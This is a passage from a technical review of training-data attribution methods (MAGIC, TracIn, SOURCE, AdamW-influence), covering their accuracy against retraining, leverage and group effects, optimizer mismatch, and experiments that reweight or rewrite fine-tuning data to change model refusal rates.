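The exact influence of *z* is the sum of these contributions over every training step that used *z*. With Adam, the chain rule also has to pass through the optimizer's running averages. MAGIC predicts the effect of deleting a set of examples by adding up their influences and reversing the sign.

TracIn's sum of gradient dot products has the same form, but uses the query's gradient at a checkpoint instead of Δₜ₊₁, so it leaves out how later steps amplify or shrink a change. Unrolling forwards, as in the recursion for *r*ₜ above, would give the same answer as MAGIC but would need a separate vector for every training example. The backward pass needs only one vector per query and scores all the training examples at once.

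The backward pass uses the training states in reverse order, and storing all of them would take too much space, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps a few checkpoints and reruns parts of training to recover the states in between. The number of stored states grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps.

### Small random removals

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on two fine-tuned language models. They trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) for four epochs on 4,608 chunks of Wikipedia text and predicted its loss on 50 held-out chunks. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on about 300,000 instruction examples and predicted its loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then removed random subsets of the training data and retrained with everything else fixed.

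With 1% of Gemma's data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while two approximate methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than chance. TRAK computes influence for a linear approximation of the model, using randomly compressed gradients. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

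MAGIC's LDS declined as the drop fraction rose towards 20%. This is expected if MAGIC computes the slope correctly but the true effect of dropping data is not linear, since the prediction error then grows as more data is dropped. At 1%, the linear approximation was clearly adequate for Gemma, so the size of the change cannot explain why TRAK and EK-FAC failed there.

Part of their failure may still come from the choice of prediction target. MAGIC follows one training run, including its data order, whereas EK-FAC ignores data order and so cannot predict effects that depend on it. But MAGIC's scores are exact only for the run it follows, and Brazilek and colleagues found that they change with the data order.

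Later tests by Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, suggest that first-order predictions stay accurate for larger data changes in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. The team computed exact influence for 500 queries on each of two models, then compared the predictions with 300 retrained models at each drop fraction.

For a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on 2,048 chunks of simple children's stories, it was 0.995 with 1% removed and 0.996 with 5% removed. The first-order prediction therefore ranked the results almost perfectly even with about 100 examples removed. The two experiments also differ in architecture, optimizer and data, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. A short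 run could also help, because the curvature of the loss has less time to affect training, so removing some of that curvature matters less.

In the BERT runs of Schioppa and colleagues, influence scores computed at the start of the run soon lost their predictive power. First-order predictions worked for GPT-2 and Gemma when they used a derivative taken through the whole run. But random removals are an easy case in one respect, because they barely change the mix of the data, whereas someone cleaning a dataset usually removes examples that resemble each other.

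### When training is not smooth

An exact derivative is of little use for prediction if it changes abruptly as the data weights change. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth in the data weights, so that doubling a small extra weight on an example roughly doubles the resulting change in the query's loss. They report that many standard training routines don't meet this requirement.

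Adam can cause such a failure because it divides each parameter's step by √v, where *v* is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. The derivative of 1/√v is −½v^(−3/2), which is very large when *v* is close to zero. The smooth version, which *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also uses, divides by √(v + c), where *c* is a small positive constant. Ilyas and Engstrom set *c* to 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2 and 10⁻⁶ for Gemma. With c = 10⁻⁸, the derivative at v = 10⁻¹² is about a million times smaller.

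This change also alters training, because parameters with very small gradients now take smaller steps. MAGIC can therefore explain a model trained with the smooth version, but its scores may not apply to one already fine-tuned with standard Adam. Before using them on such a model, one would have to check whether the two procedures produce similar models.

Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and start the attribution from there. Ilyas and Engstrom found that this was enough to make training smooth, but the attribution then leaves out the data used in those steps. Fine-tuning already starts from a pretrained model, so it may be smooth without leaving out any fine-tuning data. Exact influence over pretraining itself is a harder problem, and according to *MathaMAGICal*, its validity depends on the training recipe.

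### The cost per query

In practice, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once, so 50 queries take as much as 150 to 250 training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC take more computation than MAGIC for a single query, but hardly any more as queries are added. MAGIC is also a poor way to check one proposed deletion, since retraining without those examples takes only one run. It becomes worthwhile when there are many deletions to compare.

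Someone interested in average behavior can avoid most of this computation. Differentiation is linear, so a single backward pass from the average loss over hundreds of queries gives the influence of every training example on that average, though not on each query separately.

Chen and colleagues use the same property to estimate separate scores for many queries. The exact influences form a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example. A backward pass can measure any weighted combination of the rows. After a limited number of passes, their method estimates each row as the closest mixture of the measured combinations. Finding that mixture takes an additional forward pass for each measurement.

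MAGE and SPELL are two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to minimize the total error in the matrix, which favors queries with large influences. SPELL gives every query equal importance, which suits the LDS better. On CIFAR-10 with 500 queries and 100 measurements, MAGE recovered the matrix with a relative error of only 0.16, but its LDS at a 1% drop fraction was 0.34. A few queries with large influences dominated the total, so the matrix could be accurate overall even though most predictions were poor.

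On the fine-tuned language model, again with 1% of the data removed, SPELL's LDS for 500 queries was 0.39 with 50 measurements and 0.55 with 100, compared with 0.995 for full exact influence. Choosing better measurements would help only a limited amount, since the LDS was 0.61 even when Chen and colleagues chose the 100 directions with full knowledge of the exact matrix. Sketching can therefore make exact influence practical for more queries, but it loses much of the accuracy.

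### Leverage and duplicate examples

Linear regression shows why first-order predictions become inaccurate when the data change is large enough. As the previous section showed, the true effect of removing one example is its first-order estimate divided by 1 − *h*, where the leverage *h* measures how much the fit at an example depends on that example. The true effect is about 5% larger than the estimate at a leverage of 0.05 and twice as large at 0.5.

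The error is greater still for the example's own loss, which people use to look for wrong labels. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) works this out for squared error. If the model misses the example's target by *e*, the influence function predicts that removing the example raises its loss by 2*he*². The true increase is

$$\frac{2he^2}{1-h}+\frac{h^2e^2}{(1-h)^2}$$

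At a leverage of 0.5, this is three times the prediction. A factor of two comes from the missing curvature, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from treating the curved loss as a straight line.

Now suppose the data contain ten identical examples, each with a leverage of 0.05. Removing *k* of them takes away *k* shares of the curvature that holds the model in place, so the true effect is

$$\frac{k\,s}{1-0.05k}$$

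where *s* is the first-order effect of removing one. A natural correction is to divide each score by one minus its own leverage before adding. The table compares the results in units of *s*.

| Copies removed | Sum of scores | Sum after rescaling each score | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.26 | 6.67 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.53 | 20.00 |

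Rescaling is exact for removing one copy, but when all ten are removed and the true effect is twice the sum of the scores, it adds only about 5% to that sum. Each copy's leverage is small because the other nine keep the model almost unchanged when that copy alone is removed. The single-example correction is therefore too small for removing all ten, since it assumes the other nine remain in the data.

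Redundancy can make the error far larger. Suppose ten identical sentences are the only source of a fact. In a linear model with a target of 1, a starting prediction of 0, a gradient of length 1 and a penalty of 0.1, training on all ten brings the model's prediction to 10/10.1, or 0.99. Each sentence's score predicts that removing it alone would lower the model's prediction by about 0.001, which is close to the actual drop. The scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.01 for removing all ten, but the model's prediction would actually fall to 0, a drop about 100 times larger.

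For a general group S, the sizes of the overlaps matter. Let φᵢ be the gradient of the output on example *i*, let M be the curvature matrix with the penalty included, and let H_S be the table of values φᵢᵀM⁻¹φⱼ for every pair in the group. Its diagonal holds the leverages. If Φ_S has the group's gradients as its columns and *r*_S lists its prediction errors, the exact change in the prediction for the query is

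$$-\varphi_q^\top M^{-1}\Phi_S\,(I-H_S)^{-1}\,r_S$$

Adding first-order scores replaces the inverse with the identity matrix. Rescaling each score keeps the diagonal of H_S and drops the overlaps between different examples. When the examples are unrelated, these overlaps are near zero, so rescaling is accurate.

This can reverse a ranking, so that the group with the larger total score has the smaller effect when removed. If the scores of the ten duplicates add up to 1.0, removing them has an effect of 2.0. If ten unrelated examples have the same leverages and scores that add up to 1.5, removing them has an effect of only 1.58.

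Increasing the weight produces the opposite error. Doubling the weight of all ten duplicates adds curvature, which reduces the effect to 10*s*/1.5, or 6.7*s*. Deleting them therefore has three times the effect of doubling their weight, although the first-order prediction is the same size for both.

### Groups in real data

Predictions for groups of similar examples often do well, even though the linear example suggests they should fail badly. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested such predictions on logistic regressions trained on five datasets, with 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Most of the groups were chosen to be coherent, such as clusters of similar examples or examples with large influence on the same query.

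The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small, often by a wide margin. Because these models are convex and small enough for an exact Hessian, the errors came from the size of the change rather than from a crude derivative. A Newton step, which takes more computation because it removes the group's curvature before inverting the Hessian, was much closer to the actual effects on most of the datasets, so the main source of error was the failure to remove that curvature.

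Results were similar for natural groups, such as all the examples written by one crowdworker in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing each worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict those examples' influence on test performance. When Koh and colleagues removed all 35,000 examples by the most prolific worker and retrained, overall test performance got worse.

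They also showed that a high correlation between predicted and actual effects is not guaranteed. On synthetic data, they found groups whose predicted and actual effects had opposite signs. Even when each group consisted of copies of a single example, the predicted ranking of the groups could be wrong, because removing some groups left few similar examples in the training data while removing others left many.

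Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) explain much of this pattern through leverage. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, they divide each score by one minus the example's leverage and add the results. If most examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies their scores by about the same factor. Uncorrected scores are then too small but still in the right order, which is what Koh and colleagues usually saw.

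Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data from logistic regressions on images, text and audio. The rescaled scores were considerably more accurate throughout. On a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs, the uncorrected scores put the groups in the wrong order, while the rescaled scores stayed close to the true effects. The two scores agreed when there were many more examples than parameters or when the penalty was strong, because both conditions make leverage small.

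Fine-tuning often adjusts far more parameters than there are training examples. Without a penalty or early stopping, a linear model with that many parameters could fit every example exactly, whatever its target. Each leverage would then be 1 and each prediction error zero, so the scores would be zero even for examples whose removal matters. Short runs and damping avoid this extreme, but they do not guarantee small leverage.

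The guarantee for rescaled scores assumes that different examples overlap little, and near-duplicates violate that assumption. The method is also harder to apply to a language model. In logistic regression, one example adds curvature in one direction, so a single number can describe its leverage, but a text of several hundred tokens adds curvature in many directions, so the correction becomes a matrix. Rubinstein and Hopkins's method still requires inverting the Hessian, and they tested it only on logistic regression.

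### Restoring some of the missing curvature

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes group removal as a path along which the weight ε goes from 0 to −1/*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. The step in ε is the same size for a large group as for one example, but the path bends more for a large group because it contributes more of the loss's curvature.

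In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) add back some of this curvature. They split each group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients and calculate the parameter change from removing each cluster. They then scale each change by a multiplier before adding them, choosing the multipliers with an objective that includes the curvature of the removed examples.

They measured accuracy with R², which penalizes errors in the size of predicted effects as well as their order. For all three models they tested, a single multiplier for the whole group improved on the plain sum of scores, and two clusters, each with its own multiplier, improved the predictions further. With 30% of a dataset of dog and fish images removed from a logistic regression, going from one multiplier to two raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945. For a ResNet-9 with 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, it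 rose from 0.965 to 0.975. The uncorrected scores already ranked the groups well, so the correction mainly improved the predicted sizes. Because the predictions were compared with the PBRF and not with retrained models, the results show that the correction reduces the linear approximation's error, but not that it predicts a retrained model any better.

Choi and colleagues also found that the error tended to be larger for groups whose members had more varied scores. This variation is a useful warning, but it doesn't reveal errors caused by duplicates. Ten identical examples have identical scores, yet their summed score is wrong by a factor of two. A single multiplier for the whole group would be enough to correct that sum.

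A method that gives each example a fixed score and adds the scores cannot represent some interactions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* considers a task that needs at least one data source from each of two pairs, A₁, A₂ and B₁, B₂. Removing A₁ and B₁ does no harm, but removing A₁ and A₂ makes the task fail. By symmetry, all four sources should get the same score, so adding scores gives the same prediction for both removals. On a harder version with twelve groups of data, the direct predictions of a model that allowed interactions had a correlation of 0.164 with the actual outcomes. Reducing the model to one score per group and adding the scores lowered the correlation to 0.031.

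### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

The most direct test on supervised fine-tuning at a realistic scale had a discouraging result. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues tried to change how often models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used four models with one to seven billion parameters, each trained for one epoch on the same 64,000 instruction examples.

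They paired each of 300 unanswerable questions with a short reply declining to answer, then used EK-FAC to estimate every training example's influence on the average log-likelihood of those replies. They labeled the 1,600 highest-scoring examples helpful and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples harmful. Each set made up 2.5% of the data. For every intervention, they retrained from the same base model with the same data order.

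Deleting the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones should have made the models decline more often, and the reverse should have made them decline less often. Neither deleting nor doubling had consistent effects, and some changes went in the wrong direction. Tests with other weights and with selections of 1.25% and 5% also showed no clear relation between the size of the data change and its effect.

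Luo and colleagues then kept the selected instructions but replaced their responses with refusals to answer, which worked much better. The table shows recall, the share of unanswerable questions the model declined to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
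| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.632 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.493 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

Deleting or doubling examples also changed refusals of harmful requests much less than rewriting examples did. On HarmBench, which tests such refusals, OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 with the original data. Deleting either the helpful or the harmful examples lowered the score to 0.825. Doubling the helpful examples lowered it to 0.816 and doubling the harmful ones raised it to 0.863, both the opposite of the prediction. Rewriting the helpful examples to comply with requests lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631.

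### Why deletion had so little effect

One explanation is that the scores were wrong. EK-FAC was no better than chance in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B, though averaging over 300 queries may have made the task easier here. The success of rewriting shows that the scores identified examples where a new response has a large effect, but they could have done so by mainly identifying questions on a related subject. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, so it gives little evidence that the signs of the scores were right.

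The scores could also predict the log-likelihood correctly and still fail to predict behavior. The average log-likelihood of a fixed reply can rise without changing what the model writes, if a direct answer remains more probable. Luo and colleagues judged the interventions by the models' behavior, whereas the scores predicted the likelihood of particular sentences. A modest change in likelihood might also affect recall too little to detect, since the sampling error alone is about 0.015 for a recall of 0.4 measured on 1,000 questions.

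The size of the intervention alone is a less convincing explanation. Removing 2.5% of the data is within the range where exact influence worked for fine-tuned GPT-2. The selected examples were not random, so they could have interacted more strongly than random ones. But shared leverage usually gives a deletion a larger effect than predicted, and the observed effects were weak. Doubling should have a smaller effect than predicted, but normally in the same direction. The reversals would need a more unusual interaction, like the ones Koh and colleagues constructed.

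The predicted effects may also have been small to begin with. A ranking always has a top 2.5%, even if removing those examples would barely matter. Rewriting is a much larger intervention because it removes the original response and trains the model on a different one. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with refusals in place of the original responses, the scores rose sharply and those of the harmful examples changed sign. The influence calculation therefore gave the right direction for rewriting, though most people would have expected that direction from training on refusals anyway.

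Additional measurements could separate these explanations, starting with the average log-likelihood of the 300 replies after each retraining run. If it changed as predicted but recall did not, the likelihood was a poor proxy for the behavior. If the log-likelihood did not change as predicted, computing the exact influence on it would show whether EK-FAC had misjudged the derivative, and would take only one backward pass per model. Retraining with the selected data weighted at 0.9 and 1.1, as well as 0 and 2, would then show at what size of change the linear prediction fails.

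## Step size, run length and optimizer

Exact influence takes a lot of compute because it requires calculating how a small change in an example's weight affects every later training step. Scores that need less compute skip or summarise those steps. How much accuracy they lose depends on the learning rate, the number of later steps, and whether the formula matches the optimizer that trained the model.

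### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) divides the credit for reducing a query's loss among the training examples. If every step trains on a single example, an example's ideal score is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used it. The ideal scores of all the examples add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss over the whole run.

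Measuring these changes directly would require knowing the query before training, so TracIn estimates them afterwards. As shown earlier, a plain gradient step on *z* lowers the query's loss, to first order, by η times the dot product of their gradients. With batches of *b* examples, each example gets its own share of the step:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

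A positive score means that training on *z* lowered the query's loss. For a small network trained on MNIST, the first-order estimates for whole batches correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at each step. This supports the linear approximation over one step, but it doesn't test what would happen if an example had been left out of training.

The full sum needs the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, evaluates both gradients at a few saved checkpoints and assumes that training used each example once between consecutive checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this approximation may reduce accuracy. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent and single-example batches, both of which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic.

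### The factors TracIn leaves out

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, asked a different question: how would the final model differ if *z* had been missing from step *s*, with every other batch unchanged? To first order, the query's loss would change by

$$\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

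where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch at step *t*, and the factors for later steps stand further to the left. Each factor shrinks or enlarges the difference between the two runs, depending on the sign of the curvature. TracIn has none of these factors, and it takes the query's gradient at step *s* instead of at the end of training.

A two-step run shows the difference. Suppose θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and two identical training examples and the query all have the loss ½(1 − θ)². The first step moves θ to 0.5 and the second moves it to 0.75.

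| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the query's loss at that step | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| TracIn score | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Unrolled estimate of the rise in loss after removal | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Actual rise in loss after removal | 0.094 | 0.094 |

TracIn gives the first copy four times the score of the second, although removing either one has the same effect. The unrolled formula scores them equally because it accounts for the second step halving any difference made by the first step. The unrolled estimates are too small only because the query's loss is curved.

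Pruthi and colleagues defend their target by pointing to duplicates like these, whose joint effect a leave-one-out test can miss. The ideal scores account for that effect here, since 0.375 and 0.094 add up to 0.469, the amount the loss rises if both copies are missing. But each copy's share depends on which came first, so the scores are a poor guide to which single example to delete.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows how other examples produce this shrinkage. The paper approximates each batch's Hessian using the gradients of its examples, which turns the product into a series of subtractions. A later example subtracts more from the influence of *z* the more closely its gradient matches that of *z*. A text about quantum computing therefore has less influence on the final model if several similar texts follow it.

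The unrolled formula is still a linear approximation. Hara and colleagues prove a bound on its error for non-convex losses, but the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even if the learning rate shrinks as runs get longer. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that does not grow with run length, under further simplifying assumptions. Since both are upper bounds, only measurements can show how fast the error grows in practice.

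### Short runs and long runs

Along a single direction with constant curvature *h*, later training at learning rate η multiplies a change made *k* steps before the end by (1 − η*h*)ᵏ. For η*h* = 0.01, this factor is about 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.37 after 100. For η*h* = 0.0001, it is still 0.90 after 1,000 steps.

Now suppose *z* has the same gradient *g* throughout a run of *T* steps, and its weight is slightly lower at every step. Adding up what remains of each step's effect gives a total response of *g* times

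$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\eta(1-\eta h)^k=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}\approx\frac{1-e^{-\eta hT}}{h}$$

When η*hT* is small, this weight is close to η*T* regardless of the curvature, so the influence score is approximately the plain gradient dot product multiplied by a constant. When η*hT* is large, the exponential term is close to zero and the weight is close to 1/*h*, as in the inverse Hessian.

The same run can be short for one direction and long for another. The table compares the possible weights for a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps.

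| Curvature *h* | η*hT* | Correct weight | Dot product: η*T* | Inverse Hessian: 1/*h* | Damped inverse: 1/(*h* + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9.95 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.90 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.32 | 10 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The dot product gives steep directions far too much weight, and the undamped inverse Hessian does the same for flat ones. The damped inverse is close to correct for both if λ = 1/(η*T*), which is 0.1 here. The undamped formula is correct only if training has converged even along the flattest directions. Damping caps the weight at η*T*, the most that a run of this length could produce. In this simplified model, the damped weight is never more than about 23% too small.

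Damping therefore both stabilises the arithmetic and represents the length of the run, so a reasonable value can be calculated from the learning rate and the number of steps. Far less damping would correspond to a model trained for much longer.

### Unrolling in segments

Bae and colleagues derived this damping rule in 2024 and built a method called SOURCE on the same formula. Gradients and curvatures change during training, so SOURCE divides the run into segments and uses the average gradient and curvature within each. A segment of *K* steps contributes in each direction with weight (1 − e^(−η*Kh*))/*h*, and every later segment multiplies that contribution by its own e^(−η*Kh*). For example, a later segment with η*Kh* = 2 leaves 14% of the earlier effect.

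SOURCE approximates the curvature with EK-FAC. With six checkpoints in three segments, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function at the final checkpoint. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that SOURCE assumes gradients and curvatures within a segment are stationary and independent. Using more segments makes this assumption safer but requires more computation.

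On a small network trained on FashionMNIST, SOURCE had an LDS of 0.46 with half the data removed, compared with 0.30 for influence functions and 0.20 for TracIn. Tracking every training step was of little use without the factors for later steps. A fast version of HYDRA, an earlier unrolling method, scored 0.16. Like the unrolled formula, it uses the training example's gradient at every step that trained on it and the query's gradient at the end, but it sets every later Hessian to zero.

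Some of SOURCE's advantage over influence functions may have come from damping alone. Bae and colleagues used a damping of 10⁻⁸ for influence functions, while the rule above gives about 0.002 for this run.

Their language-model tests are now dated. The largest model was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, fine-tuned on WikiText-2. SOURCE had the highest LDS on WikiText-2 and on three classification tasks with fine-tuned BERT. MAGIC has since computed exact influence for fine-tuned models of this size and larger.

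The tests on models that hadn't finished training remain useful because they agree with the one-dimensional analysis. Influence functions beat TracIn on models trained for 20 epochs but did worse than TracIn on models trained for three. SOURCE did better than both. It also beat influence functions on linear and logistic regression after three epochs, and this lead shrank as training continued. Those losses are convex, so the early gap can't be due to multiple minima.

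SOURCE can also attribute a model's behaviour to an earlier stage of training, while methods that use a single inverse Hessian cannot separate earlier stages from later ones. In two image experiments, Bae and colleagues trained models on one dataset and then another, and SOURCE predicted the effect of removing first-stage data better than the other methods.

### What Adam changes

Formulas for plain gradient descent assume that removing an example changes a step in proportion to that example's gradient. Adam breaks this assumption. Besides the running average *v* of each parameter's squared gradients, it keeps a running average *m* of the gradient *g* itself,

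$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

and moves the parameter by −η*m̂*ₜ/(√*v̂*ₜ + *c*). The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and *c* is a tiny constant.

Suppose the first batch has a gradient of 1 for some parameter, and *z* supplies half of it. Under plain gradient descent, removing *z* would halve the step. Adam's first step has length η with or without *z*, because *m̂*/√*v̂* equals 1 for any positive gradient. Removing *z* first affects the second step, through the stored averages. If the next batch also has a gradient of 1, the second step is 3.5% shorter without *z* at the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

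SOURCE includes Adam's rescaling but treats it as fixed within a segment, so it misses the effect of *z* on the rescaling. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to account for all these effects with a method called AdamW-influence. It removes *z* from the gradient and tracks the resulting changes in the parameters and both of Adam's running averages together. This takes about three times the working memory and computation of the plain unrolled formula. For language models, they track only small random subsets of the parameters and average the scores from ten subsets.

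Deng and colleagues sort the errors of unrolling methods into three classes. Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training run, such as when it assumes the wrong optimizer, batches or learning-rate schedule. Algorithmic errors come from approximations such as the first-order expansion. System errors come from rounding and from GPU operations that vary between runs. They also affect retraining, and they were small in these experiments.

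### How well the scores matched retraining

Deng and colleagues measured the first two classes by removing one example from one training step, replaying the rest of the run and comparing the change in the query's loss with the scores. They did this for 50 examples in each language-model experiment. The GPT-2 runs lasted three epochs on blocks of WikiText-2, and the Llama 3.2-1B runs lasted one epoch on 512 instruction examples, with conversation summaries as queries. The table gives Spearman correlations for models trained with AdamW. The plain formula is an efficient version of Hara and colleagues' unrolled formula, not TracIn.

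| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 128 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 256 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.672 | 0.321 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.787 | 0.383 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.810 | 0.420 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.327 | 0.158 |
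| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.785 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer roughly doubled the correlation in most rows. The reverse test confirms that the gain came from the match, not from a general advantage of AdamW-influence. When Deng and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the plain formula had a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence had 0.047.

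The effect of run length also depends on the learning rate. Increasing the number of GPT-2 blocks from 512 to 1,024 lengthened the run from about 48 steps to 96. This cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at the highest learning rate but barely changed it at the lowest.

The Llama result of 0.665 is less reassuring than it looks, because the learning rate was so low. The run had only 64 steps but a warmup of 100, so the learning rate never reached two thirds of the listed value. In their data-selection experiments, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model at 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 80 times higher. If the trend in the table continues, the scores would be much less accurate at that rate.

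Linearisation may not be the only cause of the low correlations. AdamW-influence also approximates the Hessian and ignores most of the parameters, and the errors from both would remain at any learning rate. On a small convolutional network, the correlation rose to 0.791 as the learning rate fell to 10⁻⁵ but was 0.767 at 10⁻⁶, so reducing the step size further did not help.

### How the error builds up

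Deng and colleagues separated the sources of error on a small MNIST network. After they corrected for the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error came from the predicted change in the parameters, and very little from the curvature of the query's loss. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the removal. Near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within each batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates, including one where its ranking over the whole run was poor.

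Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, found similar behaviour over short windows in larger language models. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters for 500 steps, then compared pairs of runs that differed in one batch's gradient but used the same batches afterwards. They used a numerical derivative to predict the difference in loss over eight steps, so they tested the linear approximation itself rather than an estimate of it that takes less compute.

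When Liu and Li scaled the difference between the two gradients down to an eighth, the prediction error was about 5% of the size of the effect, and at a quarter it was about 9%. These figures are more relevant to a single example, because replacing one example in a batch of eight changes about an eighth of the gradient. At full size, the predictions ranked the peak effects of different batches with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.83.

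A one-step score can miss much of a batch's later effect. In CIFAR-10 experiments on two small networks, the immediate effect of a changed batch had a correlation of only 0.55 and 0.57 with its largest effect over the next 12 steps. Following the change through AdamW's running averages raised the correlations to 0.89 and 0.76.

It would help to know which individual scores to distrust. Deng and colleagues derive an error proxy that uses only the original run. Let *u*ₜ be the predicted difference in the parameters at step *t*. For parameter *i*, the new error at that step has a size of roughly

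$$\frac{\eta_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}\left(\|u_t\|^2+\frac{(H_tu_t)_i^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets reflects how the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move. The second comes from Adam's squared gradients and has no counterpart in plain gradient descent. The proxy is the sum of these terms over the remaining steps, and computing it takes one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

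In four tests with small MNIST networks, the proxy's rank correlation with the actual error in the predicted parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. There are no such results for language models. The proxy grows with the square of the predicted change, so the most influential examples will tend to have the highest values, and discarding every high-value example could remove the ones the user was looking for. Dividing the proxy by the size of the predicted change would give a fairer warning, though Deng and colleagues did not test this.

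### Choosing data during or after a run

Practitioners can use influence scores to select training data offline or online. Offline, they finish a training run, score all the examples against held-out queries and retrain on the best ones. Online, they score a batch of candidates at each step and train only on the best. Deng and colleagues treat both as choices of a horizon *K*, where the score predicts how using an example now will affect the validation loss *K* steps later.

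A longer horizon captures more of an example's effect but adds more approximation error. On MNIST, the best of four horizons was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. The Llama 3.2-1B experiment used a horizon of two steps. The table shows the model's perplexity (lower is better) on a question-answering test after fine-tuning on selected instructions.

| Selection method | Full fine-tuning, 50% kept | Full fine-tuning, 80% kept | LoRA, 50% kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
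|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| Plain formula, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online AdamW-influence did best in every column, but its lead over the offline version was within the variation between runs when the model trained on 80% of the data. The comparison also doesn't isolate approximation error, because online selection can respond to what the current model hasn't yet learned. The table has no random-selection baseline, so it is unclear how much any method gained. Deng and colleagues expect offline selection to remain competitive at low learning rates, in short runs or in late-stage fine-tuning.

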